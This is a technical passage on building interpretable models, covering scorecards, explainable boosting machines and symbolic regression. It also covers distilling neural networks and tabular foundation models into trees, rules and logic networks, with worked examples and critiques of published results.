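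The traditional way to train a scorecard is to fit a logistic regression with few features and round its weights. Statisticians often limit the number of features by penalizing the total size of the weights, which is known as an $\ell_1$ penalty. This sets many weights to exactly zero, but it also shrinks the rest, so the model understates their effects even before rounding. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which rounding turns the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first feature no longer counts for more than the third. A person with the last three features gets no points for them, although together they multiplied the odds by 2.3 in the original model.

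One remedy is to multiply all the weights by the same number before rounding. Multiplying by 3.45 makes the largest weight 5 and gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which preserves the proportions much better. But if these points go into the same formula, the first feature multiplies the odds by 148 instead of 4.3. The card may then rank people sensibly but give risk estimates that are far too extreme.

Ustun and Rudin measured both kinds of damage. On census records of 32,561 Americans, they built scorecards with at most five features to predict who earned more than $50,000. Plain rounding produced a card with only two features and an AUROC of 0.787, and the card's predicted risks differed from the observed frequencies by 10.5 percentage points on average. Rescaling before rounding raised the AUROC to 0.813 but increased the average difference to 19.5 points. Their own method, RiskSLIM, reached 0.854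 with a difference of 2.6 points. Rounding doesn't always harm the ranking. On 961 breast-biopsy records, the rescaled card had an AUROC of 0.846 and RiskSLIM's had 0.843, but the average difference was 16.2 points for the rescaled card and 5.0 for RiskSLIM's.

### Searching over whole numbers with RiskSLIM and FasterRisk

RiskSLIM never produces fractional weights that need rounding at the end. It looks among the whole-number cards themselves for the one that minimizes

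$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + C_0 \times (\text{number of features used})$$

Here $s_i$ is the total score of case $i$, including the constant, and $y_i$ is +1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it didn't. The first part, the logistic loss, is large when the card gives a high probability to the wrong outcome, so minimizing it tends to produce accurate risk estimates as well as a good ranking. The developer sets the penalty $C_0$ for each additional feature and the permitted range of points, such as −5 to 5.

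The census data has 36 features, so there are about 38 billion ways to choose five and give each a non-zero number of points in that range. RiskSLIM narrows the search with cutting planes. The logistic loss forms a bowl over the space of possible weights. For any scorecard, RiskSLIM can compute the loss and its slope, which define a plane that touches the bowl at that point and never rises above it. Several such planes approximate the bowl from below. Minimizing this approximation takes little computation because it doesn't require going back to the training data.

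The algorithm divides the space of weights into regions and finds the lowest point of the approximation in each one. If that point is worse than the best card so far, the algorithm drops the region. If the point has whole-number weights, the algorithm computes the true loss there and adds a new plane to tighten the approximation. Otherwise it divides the region again. Most of the work in such a search goes into making the last improvements and proving that no other card is better. On an artificial data set with 50,000 rows and 20 features, RiskSLIM found a card within 10% of the best score in nine minutes and the best card after almost four hours.

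The proof is useful when a card has to meet certain rules. A hospital might want at most three age thresholds, or require the card to include blood pressure if it includes sex. RiskSLIM accepts these rules as constraints. If the best card that meets them is too inaccurate, the team knows that the rules are too strict, because no search could find a better card under them.

FasterRisk gains speed by giving up the certificate of optimality. In the first of its three steps, it uses fractional weights and a beam search, which adds one feature at a time and keeps the ten best candidate models at each size. The search assumes that a good five-feature model contains a good four-feature model. It uses no shrinkage penalty, which avoids the overly small weights that the traditional method produces.

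In the second step, it swaps single features in and out to collect a pool of different models that fit almost as well. Finally, it converts each model's weights to whole numbers. It scales the weights by each of about 20 multipliers and rounds them one at a time, choosing the order and direction that keep an upper bound on the added loss as small as possible. Rounding one weight up can then compensate for rounding another down.

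FasterRisk remembers the multiplier $m$ and divides by it when it converts points to risk, which removes the distortion that rescaling otherwise causes:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{points} + w_0)/m}}$$

Liu and colleagues report that FasterRisk finished within minutes and matched or beat RiskSLIM's AUROC. They attribute the AUROC result to the multipliers, which allow many more distinct risk formulas with the same small points. On the home-equity credit data, RiskSLIM reached the 15-minute time limit for every card with more than one feature.

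One FasterRisk scorecard estimates the chance that a breast lesion is malignant. Liu and colleagues trained it on biopsy records, and its AUROC on new patients was 0.853.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply outlined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 |

| Total | −7 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
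|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 6.0% | 10.6% | 13.8% | 17.9% | 22.8% | 28.6% | 35.2% | 42.4% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

A 65-year-old with an oval, circumscribed lesion scores −2 − 5 + 3 = −4, which corresponds to a risk of 13.8%. The printed risks come from adding −2 to the total and dividing by about 3.27, so this one is calculated as $1/(1 + e^{6/3.27})$. The table is misleading for high totals because it gives 71.4% for every total of 5 or more, while the formula gives about 89% for the highest possible total, 9. The card applies only to patients whose doctors had already ordered a biopsy, and nearly half of those patients had cancer.

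Another scorecard in the pool, built from the same data, drops the oval shape, adds a point for being 45 or over, and has an AUROC of 0.859. A radiologist can choose between the scorecards on medical grounds.

Unlike trees, scorecards don't capture interactions between features automatically. Each feature adds the same number of points regardless of the other features, so a card can't show that a drug is dangerous only in combination with another unless someone adds a column for the combination. Each threshold also creates a jump in the score. On this card, a patient's predicted risk jumps at age 60. Adding more thresholds makes the jumps smaller but the card longer, until it amounts to a table of values for each feature.

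### Explainable boosting machines

An additive model, with its one curve per feature, allows exactly that. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released with *InterpretML*, a free software package from Microsoft, has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

$E[y]$ is the expected outcome, $\beta_0$ is a constant, each $f_j$ is the curve for one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ is the surface for a selected pair of features. The function $g$ puts the outcome on a scale where contributions can be added. For a yes/no outcome, $g$ is the logarithm of the odds, as in a scorecard. For a quantity such as a price, $g$ can leave the number unchanged.

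EBMs learn the curves by a restricted form of gradient boosting. All the curves start at zero. The algorithm fits a small tree to the current errors using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It then recalculates the errors and repeats the process for each remaining feature in turn. After the last feature, it returns to the first. Nori and colleagues recommend up to 5,000 rounds with a fraction of 0.01 when accuracy and readability matter more than training time. They also advise training on many random resamples of the data and averaging the results, which makes the curves less dependent on individual records.

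When features overlap, taking tiny steps on each one in turn divides their shared effect between them and makes the order of the columns almost irrelevant. If the algorithm fitted income completely before starting on savings, the income curve would include all of the effect the two share, and swapping the columns would change both curves. But dividing the effect makes the model harder to edit. A doctor who deletes the asthma curve from a pneumonia model may leave part of the asthma effect in place if another column records asthma medication.

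With 23 features, 5,000 rounds produce up to 115,000 small trees, far more than in most boosted-tree models. The model remains readable because each tree uses a single feature. All the trees that split on age add up to one function of age, which the software stores as a lookup table, with one number for ages 18 to 20, another for 21 to 24, and so on. Ordinary gradient-boosted trees mix several features in one tree, so they can't be reduced to one table per feature.

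Single-feature curves can't express interactions, so the EBM adds a limited number of pair terms. Testing a full surface for every pair would be slow, since 23 features form 253 pairs. The EBM instead selects pairs with an earlier algorithm by Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and others. Once the single-feature curves are complete, the algorithm makes one cut on each feature of a pair, dividing the cases into four groups, and measures how much a constant correction in each group would reduce the remaining error. It ranks the pairs by the largest reduction each achieves, and boosting fits full surfaces only for the top pairs. Each surface can be viewed as a heat map.

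A prediction takes one lookup per term and a sum. Suppose a credit model has a constant of zero and three terms. An applicant's income contributes −1.2, recent credit applications contribute 0.4, and a short credit history contributes 0.3:

$$-1.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = -0.5, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.5}} \approx 0.38$$

The applicant's estimated risk of default is 38%. Without the recent applications, the sum would be −0.9 and the risk would be 29%. The contributions are the entire calculation, so sorting them by size explains this prediction exactly.

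EBMs are the most flexible of the commonly used tabular models that a person can still examine part by part, and they need little tuning. But a model with 40 curves and 20 heat maps takes an afternoon to study. The algorithm isn't designed to use few features, and it can't represent effects that depend on three or more features at once. The tree-built curves may also have small jumps that reflect a handful of training cases, which a reader may mistake for real thresholds.

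### Symbolic regression with PySR

The earlier methods all fix the form of the model in advance, but symbolic regression also searches for the form. It produces a formula such as Coulomb's law for the force between two electric charges, $F = k q_1 q_2 / r^2$. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) describes the difficulty as searching for both the right operations and the constants that fit the data. A computer could in principle list all the short formulas that contain only variables and whole numbers, but there are infinitely many once any decimal constant is allowed.

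*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) presents PySR, a free package that evolves formulas by trial and error. PySR represents each formula as a tree whose nodes are operations, variables and constants, and by default it measures complexity by counting the nodes. The formula $3.2 + x_1$ has three nodes, and Coulomb's law has nine if $r^2$ is written as $r \times r$. Users can change this measure, since a function that is unfamiliar to most people may be routine in a particular field.

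By default, PySR starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 random three-node formulas. In each population, it repeatedly draws a small random group and usually picks the formula that fits the data best. It then changes a copy of that formula at random, for example by replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign, or combines parts of two formulas. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population rather than the worst, which stops an early success from filling the population with near-copies of itself. PySR also sometimes accepts changes that make the fit worse, which helps it move past formulas that no single change would improve.

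After many such changes, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants with a standard numerical optimizer. Without the tuning, the search would discard formulas that have the right form but the wrong constants, because they fit badly. Simplification has to be infrequent because it can remove an expression that is one change away from a potentially useful one. For example, it would reduce $x \times x - x \times x$ to zero, when one more change could have produced $x \times x - x \times y$.

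Long formulas generally fit better than short ones, so a search guided by error alone would drift towards length. PySR counteracts this by adjusting each formula's prediction error $\ell_{\text{pred}}$:

$$\ell(E) = \ell_{\text{pred}}(E) \times e^{\,\text{crowding}(C(E))}$$

$C(E)$ is the complexity of formula $E$. The crowding term, which Cranmer calls "frecency" (from frequency and recency), grows with the number of recent formulas of that complexity. This penalizes over-represented complexity levels, so the search keeps working on simple and complex formulas at the same time.

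PySR returns a list, known as a front, of the most accurate formula it found at each complexity. Suppose the best formula with 3 nodes has an error of 41, the best with 5 has 18, the best with 9 has 4.2 and the best with 17 has 4.0. Most people would take the nine-node formula, because eight more nodes reduce the error by only 0.2. The front lets developers see how much accuracy they would lose with a shorter formula before they choose one. With trees or scorecards, they have to train several sizes to see this.

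A good formula is the most compact of these models, and it is smooth, which suits physical quantities better than the steps of a tree. But symbolic regression is also the least dependable method to train. PySR doesn't prove that its formula is the best one, and because the search is random, two runs can return different formulas. Noise makes it harder to tell a correct formula from one that fits by chance, so PySR can smooth the target values beforehand or give less weight to uncertain measurements. If the data has many columns, users normally have to select a few before they start. A formula may also give extreme predictions outside the range of its training data, for instance if it divides by something that approaches zero, while a tree's predictions stay within the range of its leaf values.

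Symbolic regression is mostly used to predict quantities. Billa and colleagues used PySR only for numerical outcomes and GOSDT only for yes/no outcomes. However, PySR accepts user-defined error measures, including ones for classification.

### Choosing a form

The type of outcome and the intended user often determine which model to use. A nurse who works without a computer needs a scorecard or a very short tree. An engineer who wants to put a control rule into a data sheet needs a formula. If neither factor decides the choice, an EBM is a sensible model to train first, since it takes little effort and its curves show what a smaller model would have to capture. Curves with one or two clear steps suggest a scorecard. Strong pair terms suggest a tree, or a scorecard with an extra column for the combination. If many gently sloping curves contribute, a smaller model will probably lose accuracy,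 and the EBM itself may be the best replacement.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tree from CART | Trains almost instantly; available in every standard package | Often less accurate for its size; no way to tell how far it is from the best tree |
| Tree from GOSDT | Proves that no tree scores better on the training data; can optimize goals other than accuracy | Slow with many features or deep trees; needs yes/no features |
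| Tree from LicketySPLIT | Nearly as good as GOSDT's trees, often within seconds | No certificate; can miss patterns that need several features at once |
| Scorecard from RiskSLIM | Obeys detailed rules about its content and proves that no permitted card is better | Can take hours; struggles with many overlapping features |
| Scorecard from FasterRisk | Takes minutes; offers a pool of cards to choose from | No certificate; no interactions unless someone adds them as columns |
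| EBM | Captures curved effects and some pairs; little tuning; exact contributions for every prediction | Too long to work through by hand; splits credit between overlapping features |
| Formula from PySR | Very compact and smooth; shows the trade-off between error and length | Random search without guarantees; weak with many columns or heavy noise |

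## Building the simple model with help from the large one

The methods described so far train the simple model on recorded outcomes, without using the network it will replace. But that network may have learned patterns that the simple model would miss, especially if its developers had more data. Distillation is meant to transfer these patterns by training a small model, called the student, on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. The teacher is needed only during training, so an interpretable student fully replaces it. The extra work is justified only if the student performs better than the same kind of model trained directly on the outcomes.

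### Soft labels and the mixed loss

A lender's records contain a hard label for each borrower, which is a single outcome such as repaid on time, paid late or defaulted. A teacher produces a soft label, which gives a probability to every possible outcome.

Suppose ten borrowers submit almost the same application and three of them default. A tree trained on the hard labels may grow extra branches to separate the three from the seven. A good teacher predicts a default risk of about 30% for all ten, so a tree trained on these soft labels gains nothing by separating them. Soft labels therefore remove some of the label noise from the training data. They don't make new borrowers any more predictable, so the student's accuracy has the same upper limit as any other model's.

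Most current methods follow a recipe that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean published in 2015. The teacher's last layer gives each outcome $k$ a score $z_k$, and the recipe turns the scores into probabilities with an adjustable temperature $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With scores of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A temperature of 4 gives 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. The higher temperature makes the differences between the less likely outcomes count for more in training. The student then minimizes a mixed loss, which Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, write in essentially this form:

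$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, q_T) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}(y, q)$$

The KL term measures how far the student's softened probabilities $q_T$ are from the teacher's, $p_T$, and is zero when they match. The CE term is large when the student gives a low probability to the recorded outcome $y$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, so the student learns only from the records when $\alpha = 0$ and only from the teacher when $\alpha = 1$. The factor $T^2$ makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

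### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity, the rate at which the student agrees with the teacher, puts a limit on the accuracy cost. When the outcome is yes or no, exactly one of the two models is right each time they disagree. If the teacher is 90% accurate and fidelity is 95%, the student's accuracy must be between 85% and 95%. In general,

$$|\text{student accuracy} - \text{teacher accuracy}| \le 1 - \text{fidelity}$$

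High fidelity therefore guarantees a small accuracy cost, but low fidelity doesn't imply a large one.

In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) trained a small network on each of four public data sets, then trained one decision tree on the real outcomes and another on the network's labels. On a survey of contraceptive use in Indonesia, the network was 64.7% accurate. The tree trained on its labels agreed with it 93.6% of the time and was slightly more accurate, at 65.1%. The tree trained on the real outcomes was only 61.0% accurate. Training on the network's labels also made the tree more accurate on a data set of car ratings (96.0% against 93.4%), but it made almost no difference on census incomes (84.5% against 84.3%) and none on nursery-school admissions.

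On the car data, the tree agreed with the network in 95.1% of all cases but in only 38.5% of the cases the network got wrong. The tree was right in the other 61.5% of those cases, so the disagreement is an advantage when the tree replaces the network. It would be a serious fault if the tree were used to explain the network, because people often consult explanations to find out why a model failed.

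### Early students: TREPAN, soft trees and ProfWeight

Researchers were training trees on network outputs long before the word "distillation" became common. In 1995, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, which grows a tree from the top down, as CART does. An ordinary tree runs short of data in its lower branches; with 1,000 rows, a full tree of depth five has only about 31 rows per leaf. TREPAN generates artificial cases that belong in a sparse branch and labels them with the network, so every split can be based on a reasonable number of cases.

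In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton introduced the soft decision tree. Each question in their tree is a weighted sum of all the inputs, which gives a probability of going right instead of left, so the tree can be trained in the same way as a network. On images of handwritten digits, a soft tree trained on the real labels was 94.5% accurate, one trained with a network's soft labels reached 96.8%, and the network reached 99.2%. Distillation closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network. But every question involves all 784 pixels, so nobody could work through the tree by hand.

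*Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (Dhurandhar, Luss and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where ordinary distillation hardly helped. Engineers at a semiconductor plant wanted to predict whether an etching step would remove too much metal from a wafer, too little or the right amount. They had 5,104 measurements for each of about 100,000 wafers. A network with five hidden layers was 91.2% accurate on the most recent wafers, but the engineers preferred decision trees. A CART tree reached 74.3%, and distillation raised this only to 75.6%.

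The IBM team's method, ProfWeight, uses the trained network to set how much each training case counts when the tree is trained. The team attached a small linear classifier, called a probe, to each of several layers of the network. An easy case gets a confident, correct prediction even from the early layers, while a hard one gets it only near the end or not at all. For each case, ProfWeight averages the probabilities that the probes assign to the recorded outcome, leaving out any probe less accurate than the original tree. It then retrains the tree on the recorded outcomes, using these averages as weights.

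The weighted tree was 87.3% accurate, which closed more than three quarters of the gap. The weights probably helped by reducing the influence of cases whose outcomes were nearly random or too complex for a small tree to represent. The engineers used the new tree to identify the most important measurements and tightened their control of acid concentrations. After that, the share of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. These results come from one company's private data, and the tree still made about 13 errors per 100 wafers, compared with nine for the network.

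### Tabular foundation models and label leakage

Tabular foundation models are attractive teachers because they are often the most accurate models on small tables and among those that need the most computation to run. Unlike ordinary networks, they need the labelled training table for every prediction, so when the developer uses one to label a row already in that table, it can copy the recorded label instead of predicting it.

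*Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect on a problem with five classes. A teacher typically spreads its probability over two or three classes for a row outside the supplied table, but puts more than 99.9% on the recorded class for a row inside it. The soft label for a row inside the table therefore adds no information to the hard label.

Out-of-fold labelling prevents this. With 1,000 borrowers, the developer divides the rows into five groups of 200 with similar proportions of defaulters. To label each group, the developer gives the teacher a table containing only the other 800 borrowers, so the teacher produces each borrower's soft label without access to that borrower's outcome. Tanna and colleagues tried three, five and ten groups on 20 data sets and found no noticeable difference in the students' accuracy.

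The method was tested on 153 classification data sets, with student models made of up to 300 boosted trees. The strongest teacher model was TabICLv2.

| Model | Mean AUROC | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (teacher) | 0.908 | 151 ms on a graphics processor |
| XGBoost trained on the teacher's soft labels | 0.882 | 1.9 ms on one processor core |
| CatBoost trained on the outcomes | 0.876 | 1.2 ms on one processor core |
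| XGBoost trained on the outcomes | 0.872 | 3.8 ms on one processor core |
| Logistic regression | 0.810 | 1.6 ms on one processor core |

Tanna and colleagues report that the student retains 96.5% of the AUROC of the best teacher on each data set. This overstates how much the student retains, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Counting only the part above 0.5, the student scores 0.382 and TabICLv2 scores 0.408, so the student retains about 94%. CatBoost reaches 92% of TabICLv2's score on the same measure without any teacher. The difference between the two XGBoost models, 0.010 out of a possible 0.036, is the fairest measure of what the teacher contributed.

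The student's average lead over CatBoost was 0.011 on data sets with at most 21 features, but only 0.001 on those with more. On a data set of internet advertisements with 1,558 features, CatBoost scored 0.978, the teacher 0.972 and the student 0.950. A teacher that is worse than ordinary boosted trees can only make the student worse, so it makes sense to compare the teacher with boosted trees before distilling. The paper calls its CatBoost baseline "tuned", but nobody adjusted its settings for the individual data sets, and doing so might have removed the student's overall average lead of 0.006.

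### Do soft labels help?

One experiment in the same paper casts doubt on soft labels. Tanna and colleagues trained small neural-network students on five data sets with few features. The full mixed loss gave an AUROC of 0.829, while hard labels alone gave 0.863. The paper reports a p-value of 0.004 for this difference, but the two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test it used can't produce a value below 0.0625 with only five pairs. The experiment is also weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that out-of-fold labelling is the only indispensable step, because when $\alpha$ is 0, the teacher's labels drop out of the loss and affect only how much weight each row gets.

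*GEAR* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, helps explain the result. It returns to TREPAN's idea of labelling artificial cases. In the first stage, a generator produces up to 40 artificial rows for each real one, the teacher gives each artificial row a soft label, and the student trains only on these rows. In the second stage, the student trains on the real rows with a mixture of hard labels and out-of-fold soft labels.

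On yes/no outcomes, adding artificial rows labelled by the teacher raised the AUROC of neural-network students by about 0.02 over ordinary training. Soft labels on the real rows alone barely helped these students, and with more than two classes they made the students worse. The teacher seems to help a neural-network student mainly by labelling cases that the records don't contain. Going from one artificial row per real row to ten added about 0.01 in the first stage, but going from ten to forty added only another 0.003.

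Boosted trees did gain from soft labels on real rows. For yes/no outcomes, Qin and colleagues measured improvements of 0.007 to 0.011, close to the 0.010 in the table above. The artificial rows usually brought the total improvement to between 0.010 and 0.015. Boosted trees built with the LightGBM package got worse on problems with more than two classes, by 0.06 with one of the teachers.

So a teacher raises the AUROC of boosted trees by roughly 0.01 on yes/no problems. That gain can matter in fraud detection, but it doesn't make the model readable. A student with 300 trees of depth six has up to 19,200 leaves. It runs fast and takes little compute, but it is as hard to follow as any other set of boosted trees. The procedure doesn't require a large student, so a developer could train a sparse tree or an EBM on the same out-of-fold labels, but neither study tested this.

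On tabular medical data, an interpretable model trained without a teacher may perform nearly as well as a distilled one. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), the best LightGBM student averaged an AUROC of 0.865 on 16 data sets with yes/no outcomes. Logistic regression trained without a teacher averaged 0.857, slightly more than XGBoost and LightGBM trained the same way.

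### Students that people can read

A teacher can also help choose the structure of a simple model that is then fitted to the real data. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this for EBMs, whose standard algorithm ranks pairs of features with a quick four-group test. The paper's method, TabDistill, first gives the training table to the tabular foundation model TabPFN. For each row, TabDistill hides many combinations of features and records how TabPFN's prediction changes. Two features, such as age and income, interact if hiding both changes the prediction by more or less than the sum of the changes from hiding each alone. TabDistill counts how often each interaction appears across the rows and passes the most frequent ones to the EBM, which learns their shapes from the real outcomes.

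The EBM never trains on TabPFN's predictions, so errors in them can only lead to a poor choice of terms. Jia and colleagues compared nine methods for selecting interactions, with one to eight selected, on 79 data sets, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten features. On numerical outcomes, TabDistill's average rank by prediction error was 3.5, against 4.6 for the standard method. By AUROC the results were closer, and the standard method ranked ahead when the model had five or six interactions. Average ranks don't measure the size of the differences in accuracy, so the gains may be too small to matter in practice.

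TabDistill can also find interactions among three features, which the standard method can't. It found one among latitude, longitude and model type in the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500s, because sport and non-sport versions had different regional price patterns. A reader can inspect this interaction as one map per model type. Three-way interactions are much harder to display when the features have more values.

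Another approach replaces the network with several linear models, each covering one region of the data. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) first distils a deep network into a network with one wide hidden layer. Each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network is exactly linear across inputs that share the same pattern of on and off units. REALM then groups similar patterns into regions and fits a linear model to the real outcomes in each region.

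Almost all the loss in accuracy came from the last step, which produced the readable linear models, and very little came from making the network smaller. On a data set of forest cover types, AUROC fell from 0.995 for the deep network to 0.991 for the shallow one, and then to 0.963 for the linear models. On bicycle rentals, the typical error rose from 89 to 90 and then to 142. REALM still beat logistic regression, which scored 0.937 on the forest data. But it needed 30 linear models over 54 features, and its main version still uses the shallow network to assign each case to a region. Cheng and colleagues also tested a version that assigns cases with a linear rule, which performed about as well.

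Suh and Jha distil a large model into a network of logic gates. The first layer turns measurements into yes/no statements, such as whether an enzyme level is above 40. Later layers combine pairs of statements with operations like AND and OR, and the last layer counts how many of the resulting conditions support each class. Training uses smooth approximations of the gates, which weaken the training signal in deep networks. Suh and Jha hoped that the large model's soft labels would strengthen it.

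Distillation made little difference on average across 20 tabular data sets. Logic networks trained without a teacher averaged 76.9% balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, and the four variants of distillation averaged between 76.4% and 77.9%. The teachers averaged 85.5%. The paper highlights gains of up to 15 points, but these come from picking the best of the four variants on each data set by its test score, and some variant will usually score higher by luck.

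One of the finished networks diagnoses hepatitis C from four of the 12 available measurements. For one patient, seven conditions counted towards "healthy" and eight towards "disease". A reader can trace those eight conditions and see that some require low levels of two liver enzymes, although doctors normally worry about high ones. That is a good reason to question the model, and it would be very hard to spot in an ordinary network. Other logic networks in the study needed over a thousand operations, too many to trace by hand.

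### Exact rules from a network

All these students approximate their teachers. Lal and Mithal's algorithm, NN2Rules, instead converts a network into a list of rules that gives the same answer as the network for every input. It works on networks whose inputs are categories and whose hidden units output a weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

Their example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). With $x = 1$ for red and $y = 1$ for medium or big, its two hidden units simplify to

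$$n_1 = \max(0,\; 3x + y - 3), \qquad n_2 = \max(0,\; x + y - 1)$$

and the network predicts "ripe" when $n_1 + n_2 - 1$ is at least zero. A red, medium tomato gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. A red, small one gives $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$, and so does every yellow one. The whole network therefore amounts to one rule, which is that a tomato is ripe if it is red and not small. NN2Rules finds such rules by listing the combinations of categories that switch each first-layer unit on or off, then combining the lists layer by layer up to the output.

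The rule lists grow quickly. For networks with only nine hidden units, NN2Rules produced 182 rules on the car data and 12,802 on the census incomes. High earners in the census training data had only 1,793 distinct combinations of categories, so a list of those combinations would be far shorter. Lal and Mithal cut the census list to 553 rules by keeping only those that applied to at least one training case. These rules agreed with the network 99.2% of the time and were 85.1% accurate, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary decision tree.

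A person can check any one of 553 rules but can't keep them all in mind. Modern networks also have thousands or millions of hidden units instead of nine. Exact extraction preserves every irregularity in the network's function, including those that came from noise in its training data. It is useful for verifying what a very small network does, but a short model that ignores the irregularities is usually a better replacement.

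### VIPER and control policies

With tabular data, a developer can always train the simple model directly on the recorded outcomes, without a teacher network. Control problems, such as balancing a pole or steering a vehicle, often have no record of the right action. A network learns these tasks by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards, sometimes long after the actions that led to them. Decision trees are hard to train this way, but a trained network can supply the missing labels because it gives an action for any situation.

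The obvious method is to let the network drive, record the situations and its actions, and train a tree on the recording. The trouble is that the tree will make small mistakes and drift into situations that the network never encountered, where it has no training data and makes worse mistakes. An algorithm called DAgger fixes this by letting the student drive and having the teacher label the situations the student gets into. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees and added a way of giving priority to situations where the choice of action matters. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

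1. Run the trained network and record the states it visits, such as positions and speeds.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to all those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the collection, picking states with a high weight more often.
5. Train a CART tree on this set.
6. Let the new tree take control, record the states it visits, and go back to step 2.
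7. After a fixed number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the best one.

*MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several interacting agents, gives the weight in step 4 as

$$\tilde{l}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

$V(s)$ is the total future reward if the network stays in control from state $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the total if the controller first takes action $a$ and the network then takes over. The state's weight is $V(s)$ minus the lowest $Q(s,a)$, which is the reward lost by taking the worst action. Suppose that on an open road the expected reward is 51 for going straight and 50 for swerving. The weight is 1, so it hardly matters whether the tree gets this state right. At the edge of a drop, the reward is 50 for the correct turn and −100 for the wrong one, so the weight is 150. VIPER picks the second state 150 times as often as the first, so the tree uses its few questions to tell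 such states apart.

For networks that output action probabilities instead of $Q$ values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability. An action with a probability near zero gets a very low value, so states with such an action receive a high weight.

VIPER inherits the limits of CART, which it uses to build its trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that these trees are much smaller than DAgger's but still don't offer the best performance for their size. A more basic limit is that VIPER imitates the network's particular strategy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that when a tree can't approximate that strategy well, the resulting controller performs poorly. A quite different strategy might suit a small tree much better, but VIPER can't search for one.

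### Language models that supply words and features

Large language models can give a simple model knowledge that isn't in its training data. This is most useful for text. A simple model that counts words treats "terrible" and "dreadful" as unrelated, and learns nothing about words missing from its training examples. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with Large Language Models During Training*, used a language model to supply this missing knowledge and called the resulting models Aug-imodels.

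The linear version starts with a language model that turns each word or short phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. It adds up the embeddings of all the phrases in a text and fits one set of weights $w$ to the sum. Because the calculation is linear, it splits into one number per phrase:

$$w \cdot \sum_i \phi(\text{phrase}_i) = \sum_i w \cdot \phi(\text{phrase}_i)$$

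The developer computes $w \cdot \phi$ once for each phrase, stores the numbers in a dictionary and no longer needs the language model. To classify a film review, the finished model looks up each phrase in it and adds the numbers. The dictionary may be very long, but a person can check the calculation for any one review.

The tree version uses a language model to broaden the question at each split. If the training algorithm picks "contains *terrible*", the language model suggests related words, and the algorithm keeps those that improve the split. The question might become "contains *terrible*, *dreadful* or *awful*". Singh and colleagues found that both versions were more accurate than the same models built without a language model.

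A language model can propose new columns for a table. Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023) built CAAFE, a system that gives a language model a description of the table and its columns. The language model writes a few lines of code for a new column, such as debt divided by income, and explains why it might be useful. CAAFE keeps the column only if it improves predictions on held-out data. With TabPFN as the predictor, this raised the mean AUROC on 14 data sets from 0.798 to 0.822. Good columns could help a scorecard even more, since a scorecard can't form a ratio or a combination by itself.

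Anyone can read and recompute a feature that is ordinary code, such as a ratio. But if the feature is the language model's answer to a question about a patient's notes, such as whether the patient lives alone, the language model has to stay in use. One of the scorecard's inputs then comes from a model that people can't interpret, even if the scorecard itself is readable.

Tests of these methods on public data sets can also suffer from a form of the leakage described above. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) found in *Elephants Never Forget* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized several popular tabular data sets word for word. A language model that has seen the test rows may suggest features that score better on those rows than they would on new data. Private or recent data give a safer estimate of accuracy.

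### Searching for programs

A language model can also write the whole simple model, if something else checks the output. *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, which works this way. The user supplies a scoring program and a first attempt at the function to improve. FunSearch puts a few of the best versions into a prompt, and the language model writes a new one. FunSearch runs the new version, discards it if it crashes, and otherwise stores it with its score. Like PySR, it keeps several separate populations of candidate functions.

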